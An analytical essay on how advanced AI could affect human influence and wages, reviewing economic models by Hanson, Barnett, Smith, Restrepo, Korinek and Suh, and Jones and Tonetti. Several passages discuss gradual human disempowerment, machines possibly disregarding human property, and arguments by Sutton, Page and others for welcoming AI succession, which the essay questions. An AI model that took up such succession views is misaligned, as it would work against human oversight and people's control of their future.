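Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments serve the people they need. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in February 1918, when it needed both for the war effort. Equatorial Guinea's government has relied on oil revenue rather than taxes on its people, many of whom remained poor while average income rose to one of the highest in Africa. Norway also became rich from oil, but it remained a democracy with generous public services. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a great deal depends on the institutions a country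 has before its government stops needing its people.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, in part because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. Disabled people and children also receive support without having to work for it. But all these groups have relied on governments that still needed other people, so their experience is only partly reassuring.

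*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection is reasonable because mass unemployment could bring down governments or lead voters to restrict automation while they still have the power to do so. But an interruption would have to last to prevent disempowerment, and one country's restrictions would not stop its rivals from automating.

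Another objection is that people would have their own AI advisers, which could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise, if the advisers were honest and capable. This would keep people informed but would not remove the pressure to compete. A manager may know that replacing the last human employees is bad for everyone in the long run and still do it because the company would otherwise fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this kind of loss as unintentional and not caused by any single AI system or event. It concludes that much of the response, including ensuring that people's basic needs were met, would have to come after AI had spread.

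### Whether owning capital would protect people

People who live on shares in the machine economy could still lose influence if they spent more of their income than other owners. Suppose investments double in value every year. A family that spends half its returns, while everyone else reinvests everything, will be 58 times richer after ten years, but its share of total wealth will have fallen by 94%. If it spends only 1% of its returns, its share will fall by just 5%. In an economy growing that fast, 1% would soon pay for a luxurious life, so owners who spent that little could live well and keep most of their influence.

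This assumes that other people, and the machines, respect their property. Some fortunes have lasted through enormous economic change. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, which it acquired as farmland in 1677. But Russian landowners lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution. In both countries the owners depended on courts, police and soldiers to enforce their claims, and in Russia that protection disappeared.

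Robin Hanson has argued that machines would have reason to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws in dealing with one another. If they robbed people, each machine might fear that it would be next. The argument is plausible where the law can't easily separate machines from people. But a legal system can protect one group's property well and another's not at all. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while they took land from the peoples already living there.

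Owning capital therefore protects people well against low wages but less well against loss of control, because it works only while whoever controls the courts and the weapons has a reason to uphold the owners' rights.

### Whether replacement would be good

Some people who expect AI to replace humanity welcome it. Hans Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". Hendrycks quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who takes comfort in being a tiny part of a universe growing more complex. Hendrycks also cites Max Tegmark's account of Google co-founder Larry Page, who believed the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

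Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he based his prediction of this succession on four claims: humanity has no single government or agreed view about what should happen, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

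Each of these claims is open to doubt. Countries have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a common government. The last claim doesn't hold well even among people, since brilliant physicists usually work for politicians. Even if all four claims were true, they would show only that succession was likely, not that it would be good.

One argument for welcoming succession is that intelligence or happiness matters wherever it exists, so machines with richer lives than ours would make the world better. Someone could accept this and still object to replacement, because adding happy machines doesn't require removing people unless the two need the same resources. Nobody knows whether machines would feel anything, either. If they didn't, they could replace humanity with a highly intelligent civilisation that no one in it could enjoy.

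The comparison with children has a similar difficulty. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect the children to take their house and food while the parents are alive. Parents also know roughly what their children will care about, but nobody knows what the distant descendants of today's AI systems will care about.

Hendrycks objects that people who welcome succession confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar that makes many ill, and a tendency to distrust strangers. It also produces arms races that waste resources and cause suffering, so uncontrolled competition could be bad for AI systems as well as for people. He adds that even someone who wants AI to settle other galaxies has little reason to hurry, because a delay would put at most a few galaxies a year out of reach, while a mistake could ruin the whole future.

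## What human labour would earn if machines could do all of it

If machines could do every job, a baker undercut by a machine would face competition from machines in every other trade too. Human wages would then depend on how cheap machine labour became, and economists' models give very different results.

### Machines that first help workers and then replace them

For two centuries new machines have mostly raised wages. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tries to explain how machines could raise wages for so long and then start to lower them. His simplest model has two kinds of computer. An ordinary computer makes workers more productive, as a spreadsheet helps an accountant. An intelligent machine does the accountant's job, so the model counts it as another worker.

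As long as an intelligent machine costs more than the worker it would replace, nobody buys one, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once the machine is cheap enough, investors keep adding more until each one earns only just enough to justify its price. People compete with these machines, so they earn the same:

w = P × (i + d).

The owner of a machine that does one worker's job has to recover the interest on its price and the value it loses as the price of such machines falls. If the machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5% and the price halves every two years, it has to earn about $40,000 a year. Ten years later, a new machine would have to earn only about $1,200 a year, and a person doing the same job would earn no more than that.

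Using figures he considers conservative, Hanson calculates that world output would grow by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, and double in 18 months instead of 16 years. People who owned a constant fraction of all capital would become rich while their wages fell below subsistence.

In a more realistic version, machines take over one kind of job after another, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Each job that machines do well raises wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, while the falling price of computers lowers them. In Hanson's example, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Over that time, the price of computers falls to a quarter, and people's advantage triples in the jobs at the boundary between human and machine work. The wage therefore changes by a factor of ¼ × 3, a fall of 25%, although output per person more than doubles.

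Wages could keep rising if people's advantage in the last few jobs were large enough, or if buyers would pay extra for a human being (Which work might remain with people). Otherwise, wages continue to fall for as long as computers get cheaper. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applied the same reasoning to ems, which are computer copies of human brains. He expected competition among ems to push wages down to about the cost of an em's hardware, so ordinary people would have to live on investments.

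The model assumes that investors can immediately get as many machines as they want. Chips are scarce now, and a long shortage would keep the price of machine labour, and therefore the wage, higher than the formula gives.

### Barnett's argument from scarce inputs

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arrives at low wages without assuming that computers keep getting cheaper. He uses the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula for the output of an economy:

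Y = A × L^a × K^b.

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about a%. The wage is the marginal product of labour, which is the slope of this function:

w = ∂Y/∂L = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage. Barnett counts AGI as labour because it can do anything a worker can. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, ten times as much labour with the same capital multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.4), reducing it to about 40% of its original level. If capital also grows tenfold, that multiplies the wage by 10^0.4, which exactly cancels the loss.

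The near-term danger is therefore that machine workers might multiply faster than the factories and roads they use. Barnett points out that the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. But AGI could help build railways, so he doesn't rely on this argument alone.

His more general argument adds land, W, which nobody can manufacture:

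Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

The table gives the new wage as a percentage of the old one.

| Change, with the same technology | a = 0.6, b = 0.4, no land | a = 0.6, b = 0.3, fixed land with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 40% | 40% |
| Ten times the labour and capital | 100% | 79% |
| A thousand times the labour and capital | 100% | 50% |

A 26% improvement in technology would be enough to offset the fall in wages to 79% of their original level. On these numbers, wages would fall to a twentieth of that level only if labour and capital grew ten-trillion-fold, which is 43 doublings. The sunlight reaching Earth would limit growth long before that.

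But food prices matter more to a hungry worker than average prices do. In the same formula, the rent on land rises as wages fall, and the amount of land a day's wage can rent shrinks in exact proportion to the growth in labour. If the land that grows a worker's food now costs 1% of the worker's wage, it would cost the entire wage after labour and capital had both grown a hundredfold. General improvements in technology wouldn't help, because they raise wages and rents equally, but growing food on less land would.

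Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI because machines would also do research, but he argues that invention must eventually slow down. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Without new technology, fixed resources would pull wages down, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labour became scarce again. If machines can do the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine, even if that is below subsistence.

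That argument is about the very distant future, with no specific date. Barnett guesses, without a calculation, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

One objection to counting AI as labour is that it is a machine, and adding capital has usually raised wages. But looms and lorries raised wages because they needed people to run them. A machine that can also run the loom competes with the weaver, even if it is classed as capital. The objection is strong as long as important tasks still need people, but Barnett assumes that none do.

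### Comparative advantage and the limit on compute

Ten months before Barnett's article, the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take up time he could spend making deals.

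In Smith's main example, an AI system using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together.

The example works only because there isn't enough compute for both jobs. As the supply grows, people find fewer engineering problems worth $2,000 an hour, and the price of compute can fall. Suppose the compute for one appointment falls to $50. If an AI appointment does the work of five human ones, the doctor can't charge more than $10 for hers. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has patients, but a minimum wage of $15 would only stop people from hiring her.

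Barnett's reply to this whole line of argument is that comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by specialising and trading, but doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to eat.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to Smith's original post, argues that there might not always be trade. Few people would choose a human surgeon if a machine had a higher success rate, and five mediocre operations can't replace one good one. With Smith's numbers, a patient who needs only one appointment gains $200 from seeing an AI that charges $800, the same as from a free visit to the human doctor. If the AI charged any less, the doctor couldn't attract patients even by working for free. The response adds that explaining a job to a person may take longer than the AI needs to do it, and that the remaining jobs may change too quickly for people to retrain.

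Smith anticipated the objection that compute would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that a richer society would want more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using it would rise without limit. The history of computers suggests otherwise. Spending on computing has grown enormously since the 1950s, yet the price of a single calculation has fallen by a factor of billions. Total spending on AI could likewise rise while the compute needed to replace one doctor became cheaper every year, and the price of that compute limits the doctor's wage.

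The scarce resource also has to be one that people don't need. Smith accepted this in the original post, where he mentioned horses (Why working horses disappeared). If energy were the only limit on AI, AI owners might bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford food or fuel. He gave the Colorado River as a precedent, since agribusiness uses most of its water and nearby households sometimes run short. He thought chips were a more likely limit, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed.

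Smith (2026) made this condition much more prominent when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He wrote that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and that readers can take his post as an argument for some legal limit on data centres. He is now much closer to Barnett, since both think that human wages depend on resources that people and machines share. Smith's optimism depends on governments reserving enough of those resources for people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* had already objected that this replaces an economic argument with a political one.

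### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would limit wages if compute were scarce but kept growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work, for which he counts the energy they use along with their compute. Some work takes far more compute than other work. If α is the compute needed to match one person at a task, L people and Q units of compute together produce

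X = L + Q/α

units of that work. A person's compute-equivalent units, or CEU, are the α of the most demanding task that the person can do. If it takes one unit of compute to match a translator at translating and 50 to match her at negotiating, her CEU is 50. Once computers can do both jobs, she is most useful as a negotiator, because that saves the most compute.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to grow if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or, he suspects, academic economics.

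If only people did some of the bottleneck work, their limited number would eventually hold back everything else, so machines would work alongside them in all of it. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because a very large trading partner can produce some of the same goods as its small partner instead of specialising fully. The large partner's costs then set the price of those goods, as the machines' costs would set the price of the bottleneck work.

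A hypothetical economy with ten workers shows what happens to wages. It needs two kinds of bottleneck work, bookkeeping and nursing, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each. One unit of compute can do the work of one bookkeeper, and four units can do the work of one nurse.

| What machines can do | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
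| Bookkeeping only | 100 | 32 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Both | 100 | 35 | 1 | 29% |
| Bookkeeping only | 10,000 | 316 | 15.8 | 50% |
| Both | 10,000 | 2,510 | 1 | 0.4% |

While machines can only keep books, more compute makes nurses more valuable, because every extra unit of bookkeeping needs nursing to go with it. Once machines can nurse too, each nurse saves four units of compute, which can go wherever they are most useful. Ten nurses are then worth exactly 40 units of compute, and output is

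Y = ¼ × (Q + 40).

People and compute now add to each other instead of multiplying each other. A hundred times more compute makes the economy about 70 times larger, but a nurse still adds only 1 to output. In the general version, if A is what one more unit of compute adds to output and H is the number of people with each skill, an economy in which all work is bottleneck work produces

Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU × H),

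and a worker earns A × CEU.

People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to do it. If they earned more, it would pay to automate their jobs. People keep doing this work because it isn't valuable enough to justify the compute. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work never will be.

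### Whether average wages would rise

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a group of workers left the AGI economy and produced everything among themselves by the old methods, they would earn at least what people earned before. A competitive economy puts workers where they add most to output, so those who stay must together be worth at least as much. In the invented economy, workers earn 1, twice as much as when there were no machines.

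However, he compares wages with those in an economy where computers do no work. Workers today already earn more because of machines, as the nurses did when machines could only keep books. The nurses earned 1.6 or 15.8 then, but only 1 once machines could also nurse. So the result doesn't guarantee that wages would stay above today's level. It also describes an average, so some groups could lose a great deal while others gained.

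How far wages fall, if they do, depends on whether software or chips arrive last. If the software for nursing exists from the start and chips are scarce, nurses' wages climb to 1 and stay there, because machines start nursing only when it becomes worth the compute. If chips are plentiful and the software arrives late, wages rise above 1 and then drop suddenly. Restrepo calls the second kind of transition jagged and risky, since workers can't know whose skills will be automated next.

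### The labour share

Since wages have a ceiling and compute doesn't, the labour share shrinks towards zero. If C is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, Restrepo shows that

labour share ≤ C / (Q + C).

Suppose there are 4 billion workers and replicating each one's work takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is towards the low end of the estimates he cites for the human brain. C is then 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second.

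| Total compute, in operations a second | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²¹, Restrepo's figure for the present, from a 2023 source | 99.998% |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 9% |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 1% |
| 10⁵⁴, a speculative long-run limit that he cites | Practically zero |

The world's AI chips could perform roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations a second at the start of 2026. If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year (How long it takes to raise a person and to copy a program), it would match C in about eight years, and the limit would reach 1% about five years later. At 10¹⁸ operations a second for each worker, both dates would be nearly five years later. The formula applies only once AGI exists, so these dates aren't forecasts of the labour share.

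Even if labour's share of income were tiny, people might still be able to live on their wages, depending on how much it would cost to replace their work with computing power. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and has recently rented for roughly $2 an hour. At that price, replacing 10¹⁶ operations a second would cost about $20 an hour, which is a living wage in most of the world. Restrepo uses brain estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which give a range of $2 to $2,000 an hour. A computer may also need much less compute than a brain for the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. Wages have a ceiling in the model, but it isn't yet known whether that ceiling is above or below subsistence.

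### Why Barnett and Restrepo disagree

Restrepo's main result, in which people and compute are the only scarce inputs, resembles Barnett's example without land, in which labour and capital both grow tenfold. In both cases, everything a worker needs to be productive grows along with the number of machines, so wages don't change even though output rises sharply.

This changes if land is fixed, because workers who left the AGI economy to live by the old methods would have to outbid the owners of machines for fields and fuel. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages then fails, but he expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Barnett expects such improvements to run out eventually. They disagree mainly about how much technology can stretch natural resources, and neither has estimated this.

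Restrepo shows that wages and rents combined would still rise even if the supply of land were fixed, but workers' losses would go to landowners. A farming family that owned its fields could gain more in rent than it lost in wages, while a family that rented a flat would earn less and pay more rent.

Barnett worries that in the early years, machine workers could arrive before there are enough factories for them. That can't happen in Restrepo's main model, which has no separate factories. In Hanson's model, wages fall even without a sudden increase in machines, because investors buy ever cheaper computers until an extra one adds very little to output. In the long run of Restrepo's model, an extra unit of compute always adds the same amount.

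### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Wages could collapse before machines can do everything. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), machines take over tasks in order of the compute each requires. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so every task is essential. One unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and K/L the amount of capital per worker. If

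K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ),

labour is scarce. People do only the tasks that machines can't, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Otherwise there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, some have to do work that machines can also do, and all wages fall to what a unit of capital earns.

With ten units of capital per worker, the change comes when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do slightly more than 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the 91% mark. Only people could do the remaining tasks, about a tenth of the total, but so many workers would compete for them that pay would still fall. More capital can prevent this by giving each remaining worker more to work with. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

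| Scenario | Which tasks machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

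In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose, wages end up at about 36% of their starting level. Someone on $60,000 a year would then earn about $21,000, which is hard but survivable in most places. Someone on $5 a day would earn $1.80, well below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Smith takes comfort that the fall isn't total, but the same percentage fall would do much more harm in Malawi than in Ohio.

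If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation can be better for workers up to a point. With the same parameters, wages grow by 2% a year when the remaining tasks shrink by 1% a year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when the tasks shrink by 9% a year. It drops to 6% when they shrink by 15%, because investment can't keep up. If the tasks shrink by more than 18% a year, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there. This is why Korinek and Suh write in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

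Fixed natural resources can eventually lower wages even in the most favourable case. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% share of output in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. This supports Barnett's view that natural resources matter more than the number of human jobs. But that simulation includes no general improvement in technology, and the paper also finds that automating research would raise the returns to labour as well as capital. Which effect would be larger depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

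In an extension of the model where some workers' skills are harder to automate than others', a shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most workers' pay falls. The average wage could then look healthy even if the typical worker earned barely enough to live on.

### Income from other sources

Barnett says his forecast concerns wages, not welfare. He is broadly optimistic about how people would live, because they could also have income from investments, government benefits and charity. If machines made the economy much larger, a small share of output would be enough to support everyone. World output is now about $115 trillion a year, or some $14,000 a person. If it grew tenfold, a 10% tax on output could pay everyone $14,000 a year.

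Collecting that tax would be easier than sharing the revenue across borders. Most AI data centres are in a few countries, and taxes are national. A worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to machines in Texas would have no claim on the American government. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid.

Private ownership is very unequal even within rich countries. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold more than 85% of household-owned shares. At a 5% annual return, a person needs $600,000 of capital to live on $30,000 a year. Returns might be much higher after AGI, so a smaller sum could be enough, but only for people who had saved it while their work still paid.

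Owners would not have to share their income for firms to have customers. Everything a firm earns goes to somebody, and the owners can spend it on land, yachts or more machines. Firms would lose the customers who lived on wages and sell instead to the people who had the money.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Norway has done something similar with oil, and its national fund now holds roughly $2 trillion, more than $300,000 per resident. But the Norwegian state claimed the seabed and its oil before companies had found any. The chips and models already have private owners, so a government that wanted the same arrangement for compute would have to buy a share of it, tax it or take it.

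## Which work might remain with people

The largest falls in wages occur in models where machines end up doing every task. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back the whole economy, and whoever did them could earn a great deal. People might also keep some work that machines can do, because buyers want a person or because the machine would cost more.

### Why unlimited output of most tasks isn't enough

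Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the American economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. Their results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, output is

Y = (X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

With two tasks and σ = 0.5, this becomes

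Y = 1 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂).

Suppose a hospital produces 100 units of diagnosis and 100 of nursing, so output Y is 50. If AI increases diagnosis tenfold, Y rises to 91. Unlimited diagnosis would raise Y to 100, and any further increase would require more nursing. As long as σ is below one, output cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task. Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links.

Within a single task, a machine can fully replace a person. A firm uses the machine if

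m / r ≥ p / w,

where m and p are what the machine and the person produce in an hour, r is the hourly cost of the machine and w is the wage. If a clerk on $30 an hour checks 120 invoices and a program costing $20 an hour checks 100, the firm gets four invoices per dollar from the clerk and five from the program. It will choose the program even though the clerk is faster.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines could do some group of tasks without limit while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

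(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives the resulting rise in output for three values of σ.

| Tasks done without limit | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work at a computer, taken as half of all wages | 33% | 19% | 50% | 240% |

Their best-known result, that unlimited software would make Americans only about 2% richer, uses σ = 0.5. At their preferred value of 0.3, the gain is less than 1%. They chose 0.3 partly because it is the average in a review of studies on how easily firms substitute equipment for workers. Computers provide further evidence for a low value, since computing power has grown enormously since 2000 while the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%.

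The 2% figure covers unlimited amounts of what software already does, such as running payrolls and displaying web pages. Software that could also drive lorries or manage a laboratory would take over tasks that account for much more than 2% of income.

The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in the same job. Suppose an economy has twenty equally important tasks with five workers each, and machines can do unlimited amounts of nineteen of them. If the other 95 workers stay idle, output rises about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. If they all move to the last task, it rises about 72-fold. At σ = 0, moving them would raise output twentyfold, which is Binder's figure for the same case. A bottleneck therefore limits output much less if people can learn the remaining work, though an accountant may need years to become an electrician.

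### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to measure automation's effect on the US economy. They took official figures on output, equipment and labour for private business from 1950 to 2023, and for several industries. They wanted to explain the 1.2% annual rise in total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional workers and equipment can't account for.

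No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could in principle do and had been doing in 1950. It then estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

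A firm that switches to a machine at the moment when the two costs become equal saves nothing that day. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti write productivity growth as

people's improvement and other gains + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

For private business the figures are −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2%. In a counterfactual where machines kept improving at the same pace but took over no new tasks after 1950, the work they already did would have become so cheap that it hardly mattered to total income, and 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared.

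The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen without new automation. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth for that case. They haven't yet repeated the ChatGPT exercise to check whether its answers are consistent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Jones and Tonetti warn in the paper that their numbers may change.

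### Two simulations of the future

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of the extra output funds research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, first assuming that machines improve as fast as they have across private business, then assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

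| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Result in or before 2060 | Income 13% above its old trend | Infinite income, unless some tasks always need people |

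Infinite income means only that the model breaks down, because it sets no limit on land, energy or heat. The computer-industry version also starts in 2020, and actual American growth in the 2020s has so far been well below 4.2%. The May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) give slightly higher figures, with growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the fast version.

Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. If machines do everything, workers' share of income falls to zero. If 3% of tasks remain, machines produce the other 97% so cheaply that almost all income goes to workers, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their jobs. In the private-business version of their model, growth looks the same in both futures for the next 75 years, so people couldn't tell from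 growth figures alone which future they were heading for.

People who do the last human tasks won't necessarily be paid well, since wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model while some tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti also treat workers as interchangeable. But their examples of work that may need people for several decades include comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport, and few people could do all three.

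### The case for faster automation

Critics object that Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because they assume slow automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to an earlier draft, Coey (2026) argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies direct research at whatever is holding up production. The model also doesn't let AI speed up research on AI in particular, and its numbers come from decades in which nothing like today's systems existed. Because slow-growing human labour holds back the model's economy, Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that investment can increase.

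Some of Coey's criticism is less damaging than it sounds. Companies had the same reason to remove bottlenecks in 1970, so the historical pace of automation already includes their efforts. The model also allows for digital workers, since they are machines that can do a great many tasks. Coey's strongest point is that the past may be a poor guide to the arrival of digital workers. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of anyone's job.

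The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030 and thinks the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Once robots can do this work, he argues, the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, and the value of σ for human tasks would hardly matter. But he gets his date partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to physical tasks, and those horizons come mainly from software.

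How much the pace matters can be read from an approximate formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper. If x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, growth eventually explodes when

(0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

is greater than one. This applies when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. At σ = 0.3 the threshold is 1.75% a year, and the private-business figure is 1.7%. Their slow simulation is therefore only just on the slow side. Even there, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. A modest increase in the pace of automation would change the eventual outcome, but a large one is needed to change the next twenty years.

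In his slides, Jones predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with his critics mainly about whether that change will take five years or thirty.

### Tasks that people do more cheaply

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person. One reason is that preparing an AI system for a particular job costs the same whether it does the job once or a million times. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this fixed cost into a model of automation and applies it to computer vision. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train a system to inspect one product, and each inspection then saves 50 cents. A factory that makes a million items a year recovers the cost in under three months. A workshop that makes a thousand would need 200 years, so it keeps its human inspector.

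Small firms and unusual jobs could keep human workers long after large factories have automated the same task, because they have less work over which to spread the cost of setting up an AI system. But this protection weakens as AI becomes more general. If a model can inspect any product after reading a page of instructions, a small workshop pays almost nothing to set it up.

Restrepo forecasts that computers would take over all the work that growth depends on. In *Discussion*, a comment on that forecast, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that cost could delay this. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that machines could already do, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They think the economy could take so long to reach AGI that the transition would matter more than the end state.

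They also doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper at the same pace. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient chips contributed a factor of only 45. Most of the improvement came from spending more. If progress in algorithms slowed, more capable AI would require proportionally more money, and some technically possible automation would never be profitable. This is a reason to expect automation to be delayed, but not to expect any particular job to stay human permanently.

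### Work that buyers want a person to do

Cheaper computing wouldn't affect work that people value because a human being does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but it couldn't replace one in the Olympic 100 metres, because spectators care about human effort and achievement. Chess still has human champions for the same reason, and in 2024 two players competed for the world title and a prize fund of $2.5 million.

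Restrepo answers the more general claim that some work needs a "human touch". He asks the reader to imagine an AI therapist that performs as well as the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is never tired or busy. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist, or that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. In his model, a preference for people just means a machine needs more compute to make up for not being human.

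This argument is convincing for diagnosis, since parents want the child to recover much more than they care who found the illness. It is much less convincing for sport, where a machine's better performance isn't a substitute at any price. Therapy and care are harder to classify, because a lonely person may want comfort, which a machine might supply, or may want another person to choose to spend time with them, which a machine can't provide.

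Experiments have found that people prefer human care, at least when a machine costs about the same. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment. When the students expected a doctor to make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when they expected a computer. In other experiments in the series, participants were willing to pay less for care from a machine. They tended to think a computer would overlook what was unusual about them.

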